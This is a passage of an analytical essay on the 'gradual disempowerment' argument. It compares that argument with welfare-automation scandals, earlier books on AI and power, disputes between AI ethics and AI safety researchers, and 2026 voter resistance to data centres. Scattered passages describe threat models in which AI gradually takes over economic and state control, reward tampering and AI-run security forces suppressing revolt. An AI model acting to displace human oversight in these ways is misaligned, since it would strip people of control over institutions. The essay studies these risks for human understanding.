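In both countries, people who could have stopped the harm pointed to someone else's approval. Dutch tax officials relied on the courts, which had accepted the officials' own interpretation of the law. Australian ministers relied on an Ombudsman who had relied on their departments. Both are real cases of what Kulveit calls a shell game, and neither required advanced AI.

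Implicit alignment protects a whole population better than it protects any particular group within it. The people affected were among those the state needed. DutchNews.nl (2023) describes the Dutch victims as thousands of working families, and Robodebt pursued people over wages they had earned. But both states' general need for workers and taxpayers did little to protect a minority who were poor, scattered and suspected of cheating.

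Neither scandal can show what happens when a state stops needing people, because both happened while the state still needed them. They do show that courts, parliaments and watchdogs can fail for years even in good conditions, which lends some support to Kulveit and colleagues' fourth premise, that votes, laws and property do not hold by themselves. But the same institutions eventually corrected the policies, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can repair structural harm.

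The repair depended on people in many jobs. Tribunal members ruled against the department, lawyers took cases to court, and journalists published the victims' stories. In 2017 a Dutch tax official wrote an internal memo arguing for compensation, but it never reached the minister. If AI did most of those jobs, a mistaken policy might meet much less resistance.

The law professor Terry Carney was one of the tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he assesses the reforms that followed and finds that they protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. A clear right of appeal would have helped many victims, but it would not have removed the pressure to find savings in the welfare budget, which produced the scheme.

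### Earlier books on automation and power

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, had described a similar pattern before either scandal ended. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), she investigated Indiana's attempt to automate its welfare offices. From 2006 the state replaced caseworkers who knew particular families with call centres and a computerised queue of tasks, so nobody followed an application from beginning to end. A single missing document could count as a failure to cooperate. Over three years Indiana rejected more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. The governor cancelled the contract in 2009.

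Eubanks argued that such systems distance the public from the poor enough for it to accept inhuman choices. She also warned that governments test these tools on poor people first and may later use them on everybody. That warning partly overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' claim about people in general, but she explains the process differently. She argued that governments automate welfare because they have long wanted to control and punish poverty, while Kulveit and colleagues expect even well-meaning institutions to replace people.

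Other scholars studied the workers the AI industry depends on. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri followed people paid small sums for online tasks that software cannot do. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and the company's software cannot match his face to his photograph. A woman in India has moments to decide whether he is the same man. Gray and Suri expected automation to keep creating such work, because each advance would lead companies to attempt something new that software could not quite finish.

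That is nearly the opposite of the first premise, that AI becomes cheaper than people in nearly all roles. It may also be temporary, since AI now does many of the checking tasks that online workers did in 2019. Like foreign workers in the Gulf, these workers have little influence because they are easy to replace.

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford traces AI back to lithium mines, warehouses and photographs used without their subjects' consent. She describes AI as an extractive industry that serves companies and states that are already powerful. The concentration of power she documents fits gradual disempowerment well. But the industry she describes still depends on people for labour and data, and her main complaint is how badly it treats them.

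Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar of business and technology, came closest to the third premise, that institutions served people largely because they needed them. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is mostly about how companies such as Google and Facebook record people's behaviour, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions to advertisers. Near the end, Zuboff argues that earlier capitalists depended on ordinary people as workers and customers, and that this dependence encouraged fairer treatment and helped democracy grow. The new companies employ few people for their size, and their paying customers are other businesses.

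Zuboff described implicit alignment without using the term, and applied it to one industry six years before Kulveit and colleagues applied it to society as a whole. The companies she described still needed people's behaviour as raw material, though, and she did not ask what would happen if armies and tax offices could do without people too. The writer Cory Doctorow objected that she had overrated the companies' power to control behaviour, and that monopoly explained more of their influence.

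The political theorist Langdon Winner made the oldest of these arguments in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He asked why people so often feel that technology is out of control when machines have no will of their own. He argued that large technical systems need certain conditions to work, and people gradually rearrange their lives and institutions to provide them. Winner called one part of this process reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have.

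The Dutch tax office is a good example of how a means of enforcing a policy can start to shape it. The office introduced extra checks to catch fraud, but the second parliamentary inquiry found that because the checks had to pay for themselves, officials had an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none.

As a remedy, Winner also proposed that people sometimes disconnect a technology on purpose, to learn what they had come to depend on and whether they still wanted it. A government could do this now by turning off an AI system in one tax office for a month to see how many officials could still do the work, which is hard to learn in any other way before an emergency.

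### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

None of these books presented its findings as a risk to humanity's survival, and many AI safety researchers regarded social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. In January 2024, Kasirzadeh tried to connect the two subjects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

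Kasirzadeh's illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is named after the initials of its elements: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. All were familiar subjects in AI ethics, and she cites Crawford and Zuboff among her sources.

The scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund it properly. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

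Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

Each ingredient has some evidence behind it, but the scenario's most important claim is that they would combine. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread everywhere. It is much weaker evidence that they can be irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years. (Jedlička's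 objection about missing opposition applies to her scenario too.)

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions could keep working extremely well while serving people less and less, whereas in Kasirzadeh's they break down. A government could prevent her catastrophe by protecting its power grids and regulating deepfakes, but these measures would do almost nothing to stop gradual disempowerment. Disempowerment might be easiest to miss in a calm, prosperous and secure country, because no single event would force anyone to ask who was making the decisions.

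Kasirzadeh's advice on monitoring suits both scenarios better. She recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that no single bank can see. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Such a network might have noticed that Dutch courts and tax officials were relying on each other.

### The six premises compared

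The claim that ethics scholars had already described gradual disempowerment is correct for some of its premises and wrong for others:

| Premise | What earlier work had shown | What Kulveit and colleagues added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes cheaper than people in nearly all roles | Governments automated particular tasks, often badly, and companies hid the people who finished the work | Nearly all roles, including decisions, art and companionship |
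| 2. Competition makes institutions adopt it | Savings targets and political pressure drove automation in welfare | Pressure that continues even if every institution would prefer to stop |
| 3. Institutions served people because they needed them | Zuboff argued this about companies | The same argument for states and culture, and for people in general |
| 4. Votes, laws and property do not hold once the need is gone | Courts, parliaments and watchdogs failed poor minorities for years | Failure for the majority, with no later correction |
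| 5. Losses reinforce one another | Dutch officials and courts strengthened each other's mistakes, and Kasirzadeh described wider feedback | One common cause, the falling need for people, behind losses in every domain |
| 6. The result is irreversible and existential | Kasirzadeh described an irreversible collapse | Permanent loss of influence without a collapse |

The displacement of accountability was the problem ethics scholars had documented best. By 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, Eubanks and the two national inquiries had already shown how an institution could make thousands of harmful decisions while everyone involved believed somebody else was responsible.

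AI ethics research before 2025 had mostly not considered that society might stop needing people. Zuboff was the important exception, and economists such as Korinek and Stiglitz had come closer to the idea than most AI ethics scholars. Scholars of hidden labour had good reason not to expect it, because they kept finding that automated systems depended on human workers.

The parts of the argument that ethics scholars had documented are better supported, because they rest on court rulings, interviews and official statistics, while nobody can yet observe a state that needs no workers. The older research therefore makes the early stages of gradual disempowerment more believable without making the final stage much more likely. A reader who accepts everything in the table's middle column could still think that institutions will always correct themselves eventually, as the Dutch and Australian ones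 partly did.

### Losing agency one user at a time

Much current ethics work is about people losing control to AI but rarely mentions human extinction or the long-term future. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argued that an assistant must balance the interests of its user, its developer and society. An assistant that books a more expensive hotel because the hotel pays its developer a commission has failed its user, even if the user is happy with the room.

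Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face went further in February 2025. They argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They distinguished several levels of autonomy, from a program in which a model only processes text to one in which it writes and runs its own code. As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way and people prevented a disaster by checking other sources. Mitchell's later work on how long use of AI wears down the ability to supervise it adds a reason to worry that people may become less able to do such checks.

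The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping chess programs, translation software and face recognition under one name is part of the marketing. If she is right, the first premise is badly posed, because no single "AI" exists that could become cheaper than people at everything.

Bender's objection was stronger when each task needed its own system. The same general-purpose models can now write software, prove theorems and draft replies to patients, so an employer can replace several kinds of worker with one product. But it is still useful to ask, as Bender does, which system is being discussed, who built it and for what purpose. In Australia, these questions would have revealed a rule that divided a year's income into equal parts, and far fewer people would have trusted it as grounds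 for accusing anyone of owing money.

The royal commission similarly wrote that a trustworthy system "must be designed with human agency at its centre", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, plain-language explanations and independent scrutiny of the rules.

These measures protect the agency of each person dealing with a system, which the victims of Robodebt lacked, but they may not protect the influence of people as a group. Suppose a benefits office gives every applicant the right to a human review, and its AI becomes so accurate that only one applicant in ten thousand asks for one. The office then has little reason to employ more than a few reviewers. If the government later changes the rules unfairly and a hundred thousand people ask for a review at once, they will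 all still have the right to one, but the office will have far too few reviewers to handle their cases.

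## Disputes over credit and citation between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety were disputing credit almost two years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The best-known dispute, over a footnote, began in March 2023.

### The pause letter

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It collected more than 1,800 signatures within days, including Elon Musk's.

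In the first sentence, the organisers warn that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be very dangerous for humanity, and claim that extensive research supports this. A note to that sentence lists twelve works alphabetically, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that ever bigger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training data, and produced text so fluent that readers imagined a mind behind it. Its concern was not that the models were becoming as clever as people. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team when they wrote the paper. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over it. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her, though Google maintained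 that she had resigned. Mitchell was forced out early the next year.

The four authors replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of the DAIR Institute, which Gebru had since founded. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes it at length. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted people to worry instead about the companies building AI, which were "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities".

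In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote. Citing people, he said, "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That is a reasonable account of what a citation means, but it doesn't justify this one, because the sentence is about human-competitive intelligence, one of the phrases the four authors singled out as hype. The institute could fairly have cited them for the claim that language models do harm.

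Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, objected for a different reason. In a 2022 paper with Benjamin Bucknall, she had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She and Kasirzadeh were among the early scholars who tried to connect present-day AI with existential risk, which the four authors were unwilling to do. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents.

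In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers answered that they were also concerned about present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of economic power, and that these "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The problems can indeed be addressed together, but they may still compete for journalists' attention and legislators' time, which was closer to the critics' concern. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, made this complaint, arguing that worries about a distant catastrophe had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks". Proponents of AI as normal technology therefore shared this grievance with ethics scholars before their view had that name.

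### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI might outsmart people and take control. In a CNN interview that week, he called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had helped organise Google employees against a military contract and left the company in 2019. She says she was pressured to leave, though Google says it was her choice. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms were existential, given their effects on Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs.

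Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, which a biased hiring program isn't, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the existence of the person harmed. Hinton could accept everything she said about the harm and still rank his own concern higher, because he was comparing how many people might die.

Whittaker's second complaint was separate from the question of which risks matter most. She said she had not seen Hinton support colleagues who were losing their jobs for raising concerns, even though he was one of the most respected people at the company. Mitchell said much the same to the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023). Hinton told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Whittaker agreed but doubted that it was more effective. She argued that employees who stay can collectively refuse to work, and that a company cannot function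 without them.

That is implicit alignment within one company. Whittaker trusted workers to restrain Google because Google needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of restraint. AI safety researchers could have learned from her experience of organising, and she might have found Kulveit and colleagues' argument useful for explaining why organising could become harder. Instead, the public argument that spring was mostly about whose fears were more serious.

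The dispute was also about whose warnings people listen to. Whittaker said that women, particularly Black women, had usually raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI, and that people took notice only when "the father" of the field joined in. *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, published by Rolling Stone India in August 2023, gave a similar account. This is a complaint about credit, but a longer list of references would not settle it, since Hinton was speaking on television, where nobody expects citations.

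In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender objected to calling the divide between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism", because the word implies that they were once a single whole. Her point complicates complaints about credit, because if the two fields grew up separately, people in one are more likely to have reached a conclusion without taking it from the other.

### How separate the two fields are

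Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI ethics and AI safety. They began with 102,329 conference papers and used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to pick out those that belonged to either field. They counted a paper as purely safety (2,874 papers) or purely ethics (2,959) if all its matching keywords came from one list. Only 609 papers matched both lists. They then looked at who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

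Their headline figure is that 83% of collaborations stay within one field. Of every 100 pairs of co-authors, about 47 consist of two safety researchers, 36 of two ethics researchers, and 17 of one from each. The mixed pairs make up 27% of the pairs that include a safety researcher and 32% of those that include an ethics researcher, so neither group is much more inward-looking than the other.

These numbers are consistent if the pairs include only authors who work purely on safety or purely on ethics. However, 51% of the authors in the network belong to a mixed group, with papers or keywords from both lists. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between specialists, but it also suggests that about half of regular authors do at least some work on both subjects. How much is uncertain, because a single stray keyword could put someone in the mixed group.

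Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many colleagues, as is common in other fields. The distance between researchers is better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

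Co-authorship does not measure citation. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that two scholars could cite each other in every paper without ever writing one together. Co-authorship also cannot show that one side neglects the other, because a joint paper requires both sides to take part.

They believe the divide has spread to policy. In their view, international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics leaves out long-term catastrophe. This is a little unfair to the safety side, since the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 has a section on bias. UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

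Safety researchers, in turn, complain that engineers can find it hard to act on calls for justice or inclusion, because these seldom specify what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It carries less weight than usual here, because Kulveit and colleagues' own call for research on aligning an entire civilisation gives engineers even less guidance.

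### What safety papers are about

Both sides of the dispute tend to assume that AI safety means preventing a takeover. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this assumption against the research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with "safe", "robust", "align" or a related word, and added others by following references from eleven influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the kind of risk each paper addressed.

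The largest of the eight groups of papers was about problems caused by noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. Other large groups were about monitoring AI systems and correctly specifying what they should do. The few papers on existential risk fell into the smallest group, along with work on agents that tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine.

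By that account, researchers worried about existential risk have a weak claim to the field's name, since engineers working on reliability have written much more of its literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the narrower picture of the field does harm by putting off people who care about safe AI but doubt predictions of catastrophe. They describe the resulting atmosphere as "divisive and sometimes unhealthy".

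Their method favours this conclusion to some extent. A search for "robust" returns many statistics papers whose authors may never have considered their work AI safety. They acknowledge leaving out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The search ended in November 2023, before either Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk or *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Their results give a useful picture of peer-reviewed research, but the idea of gradual disempowerment came from outside it.

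### Who Kulveit and colleagues cite

Readers can check the complaint about citation directly, because the reference list in *Gradual Disempowerment* has only 70 entries. Sorting each one by its main subject, and counting borderline cases as ethics, gives these totals:

| Field | Works | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and existential risk | 20 | Takeover, misuse, testing, competition between AI systems |
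| Political science and public administration | 13 | Taxation, state-building, repression, officials' discretion |
| Economics and business | 11 | Automation, national accounts, consumers |
| AI ethics and the social or legal effects of AI | 7 | Hiring, human rights, law, accumulative risk |
| Everything else | 19 | Cultural evolution, media history, journalism, blog posts |

A strict count would include only four of the seven ethics entries. The other three are borderline: an essay on algorithms in the media, a book on law and smart technology, and a paper on harmful uses of generative AI.

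Kasirzadeh is one of the four, and Kulveit and colleagues quote her definition of accumulative risk but don't explain how their own scenario differs from it. They don't cite Eubanks, Gray and Suri, Crawford, Zuboff, Winner or *Stochastic Parrots*. They also omit Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 paper, which would have been one of the most relevant sources and which the pause letter did cite.

Kulveit and colleagues' survey of related work has headings for philosophy, for economics, history and sociology, and for AI research, but not for AI ethics. Kasirzadeh appears under philosophy. The section on economics, history and sociology includes a paper that Leggett presented at a 2021 conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper, which they quote at some length, describes corporations as machines that pursue a return on capital more effectively than any individual capitalist could. So they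 read some work from ethics venues, but they didn't treat ethics as a body of research with its own findings.

Omissions are common in the other fields too. The reference list includes neither Acemoglu's work on automation nor Ross's on oil and democracy, which bears directly on the comparison with rentier states. Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to work together, yet their 58 references include neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence of hostility, or even of indifference.

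The audit covers only one direction. To find out whether ethics scholars neglect safety research to the same extent, someone would have to do the same count for recent ethics papers on loss of agency, such as the one by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on how prolonged use of AI weakens human oversight. The older books cannot be used for this because they could not have cited a paper from 2025.

### Three separate complaints

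The critics of 2023 were writing before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published, so their complaints do not automatically apply to it. People also tend to confuse three accusations: failing to cite earlier work, taking credit for someone else's idea, and drawing money and attention away from the people who had the idea first.

Scholars can be properly cited and credited and still have a grievance. The Future of Life Institute cited *Stochastic Parrots* and did not claim its ideas, but the paper's authors were still angry. Or suppose a foundation has $1 million for research on how automation weakens citizens' influence over the state. If it gives the money to a new team of AI safety researchers who cite every book on automated welfare and take no undue credit, the people who spent years interviewing claimants still have no grant. If it gives the money to those people instead, they have little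 reason to care about a missing citation.

The complaint about Kulveit and colleagues' citations is partly justified. They acknowledged Kasirzadeh and a handful of others but left out most of the scholars who had documented how institutions hand decisions to machines. The usual excuse is that the two fields publish in different places. That explains missing an obscure conference paper, but it is much less convincing for *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which newspapers around the world reviewed.

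The charge of taking credit is weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues had close sources in their own field and no need to borrow from ethics scholars. They present their work as generalising earlier arguments about single systems, such as the economy, and name several predecessors from AI safety. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which society gets better and better at pursuing whatever it can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined companies gradually handing control to AI under competitive pressure, until the companies traded mainly with one another and had no reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues say this scenario matches theirs.

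Even the third premise, that institutions served people because the institutions needed them, has older sources in the reference list. Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi both studied how rulers who wanted taxes and soldiers had to bargain with their subjects. Zuboff later applied similar reasoning to technology companies. Historians and political scientists probably have the strongest claim to the premise of anyone outside AI safety.

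Scholars who reach a conclusion independently have a good answer to the charge of taking credit, but they should still cite those who reached it earlier, once they know of that work or could easily find it.

The complaint about money and attention is the hardest to judge because it depends on what funders and journalists would have done otherwise. Reference lists cannot show this, though experiments can test part of the claim about attention. Unlike the organisers of the pause letter, Kulveit and colleagues give funders a reason to pay for research on tax offices, courts and labour markets, which ethics scholars and social scientists already study. Those scholars may not receive the money, however, since funders often give to people they know.

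Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that their claim is about everyone losing influence rather than the poor suffering injustice. They say in a footnote that they take no position on whether present institutions are ethical or just, but they do assume that these institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. The uncited scholars had spent years showing that this depends on which people one asks. An Indiana family that lost its benefits over a missing document, or a Dutch parent falsely accused of fraud, would not have called the welfare system fairly aligned.

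If Kulveit and colleagues had cited that research, they would have had to say whom institutions serve now, and why they serve some people so much better than others. Their theory suggests that institutions neglect people they can easily do without. If that is right, the treatment of welfare claimants is some of the best available evidence for the third premise. If governments mistreat claimants for other reasons, such as a wish to punish poverty, then being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

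## Whether people would notice the loss and resist it

Ethics scholars complain that Kulveit and colleagues left out earlier research on institutions. In August 2026, Petr Jedlička published the fullest direct response to the gradual disempowerment argument. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues also left out how people would react.

Feedback is positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it counteracts it, as a thermostat does. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, as does Kasirzadeh in her "perfect storm" scenario. Neither scenario includes a negative feedback loop in which people lose their jobs, organise and force governments to change course.

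He therefore calls both scenarios technologically deterministic. In its strong form, technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but less than technology influences society. Jedlička sees some value in deterministic thinking, since limits on energy, for example, will constrain AI whatever people believe about it. But he thinks it hides the moments when people could change a technology's direction.

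### How reactions could change the course

People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in revolution, and Jedlička notes that both his followers and his opponents organised around that prediction. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions partly to win workers away from the socialists. Warnings about disempowerment might similarly lead governments to act in time.

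Beliefs can also misdirect the reaction. Jedlička remarks that the real cause of layoffs matters less politically than whom the public blames. Resistance to AI could start early if people blame it for layoffs it didn't cause, and might never start if they blame immigrants or bad managers for layoffs that AI did cause.

People have long resisted machines. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, on whom he relies, judged the Swing rioters the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

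Jedlička also expects people to organise in favour of AI. Employees of AI companies and their many suppliers would share an interest in the industry's growth. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. He thinks those who lose out may organise better than people who lost out in the past, since many are skilled professionals. But payroll data on jobs exposed to AI show employers hiring fewer young people and dismissing few workers. That could make organising harder, because people who were never hired have no colleagues to strike with.

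Jedlička's next mechanism is lock-in, which makes an early choice hard to reverse. British railways once used two track widths. The wider one performed better in official trials, but far more track already used the narrower one, and in 1846 Parliament made it the standard for most new lines. Early decisions about AI could be just as durable. This supports his claim that the future could branch, but lock-in is itself positive feedback. It would entrench a tax office's dependence on AI as readily as a rule that keeps people in charge of courts.

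Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different results from the American market. Countries have already diverged on nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of protest. Competition did not force Germany to keep them open. However, Germany had other sources of electricity and could import more, while a country that refused AI might have no comparable substitute.

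The last two mechanisms are psychological. People form attachments to whatever responds to them reliably, and Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. People also show reactance, an urge to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away. When Miami banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, researchers found that people there rated them more highly than people did in Tampa, where shops still sold them.

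Jedlička expects reactance to turn some people against AI that restricts or watches them. The detergent example suggests that once people are used to an AI doctor or companion, they may also get angry at a government that tries to limit it.

### The idea of a social singularity

Many writers on AI expect a technological singularity, a point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that the social upheaval could come first. If enough people believe the singularity is near, their reaction may change how companies build AI or whether they build it at all. He calls this a social singularity. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect the technology, so protest or slow regulation alone would not qualify.

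The idea usefully separates two events that most forecasts treat as one. It is much less useful for prediction, because Jedlička doesn't say how strong a reaction would have to be and accepts that experts rarely foresee revolutions. An observer could probably recognise a social singularity only after it had happened.

### What Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance

Jedlička writes that the two scenarios reduce people to "relatively static onlookers". This is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the companies that profit would oppose such efforts. They also consider the objection that the economy, the state and culture could check one another. They treat revolution as the public's last resort, and fear that security forces run by AI would remove that option. Jedlička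 mentions this fear but says they develop it only in passing.

Jedlička is right that "Gradual Disempowerment" does little to develop the idea of resistance. It presents resistance mainly as something that would fail, and says little about who would organise it, how early, or what it might win before it failed. The paper does propose limits on AI, though as stopgaps, and it calls for help from sociology, of which Jedlička's paper is an example.

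The charge of determinism is harder to settle. Both papers cite a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that determinists and their critics can be right at different scales. People in one town or workshop have a lot of freedom in how they use a technology. But military and economic competition can still push whole societies along a predictable path, because those that refuse a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. This is nearly the same as Kulveit and colleagues' second premise. To refute it, a critic has to show that resistance can survive competition, not only that it occurs.

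People could also remain able to recognize a problem but lose the ability to solve it. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on existential risk, addresses the question "if something gets bad enough, why don't people just stop it?" Its answer starts from a distinction between the capacity to work out what is wrong and the capacity to do something about it.

In a simple model, people's motive to resist grows in proportion to the influence they have lost, their means of resisting shrink in the same proportion, and the strength of their resistance is motive multiplied by means.

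| Influence lost | Motive | Means | Strength of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In this example, resistance is strongest when people have lost half their influence. When they have lost 90%, they have nine times as much reason to resist as when they had lost 10%, but they resist no more effectively. Jedlička's negative feedback does operate, but it weakens when people need it most. A movement that started early, in response to a warning, would avoid this problem.

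### The vote against data centres

The largest popular reaction to AI so far came in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). All but one went against the industry (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and at least five banned all data centres. Some of the measures in other states were only advisory.

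The campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union reports in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) that 77% of about 266,000 votes were for restrictions, though it uses a different count, of 47 measures. That makes about 205,000 people, a tiny part of the national electorate, but opposition extended beyond those towns. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) showed that big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community.

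Investors reacted before anyone had passed a new national law. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq index fell by 5.5%, and the seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). The index regained only about 1% the next day. Jedlička could fairly cite this as an example of expectations having real effects, but President Trump kept defending the construction boom, and nothing suggests that AI companies changed course.

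The elections also provide some evidence against the fifth premise, that companies can turn money into political protection. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, Senator Darlene Graham took $4.5 million from the industry and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because congressional Republicans generally favoured data centres and voters had several other reasons to turn against them.

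Opponents of data centres did less well in state legislatures. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to cut tax subsidies for data centres, but only eight states passed them, according to CBPP, an American think tank. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported that Maine's legislature voted to pause construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The one local exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where a Texan company is already building a multibillion-dollar data centre. Residents voted by 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for future large projects. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor denied the vote was a referendum on data centres. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters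 of the measure blamed a campaign against it. Counter-mobilisation of the kind Jedlička describes can evidently work, at least in a small town where 430 people voted.

### What the voters were resisting

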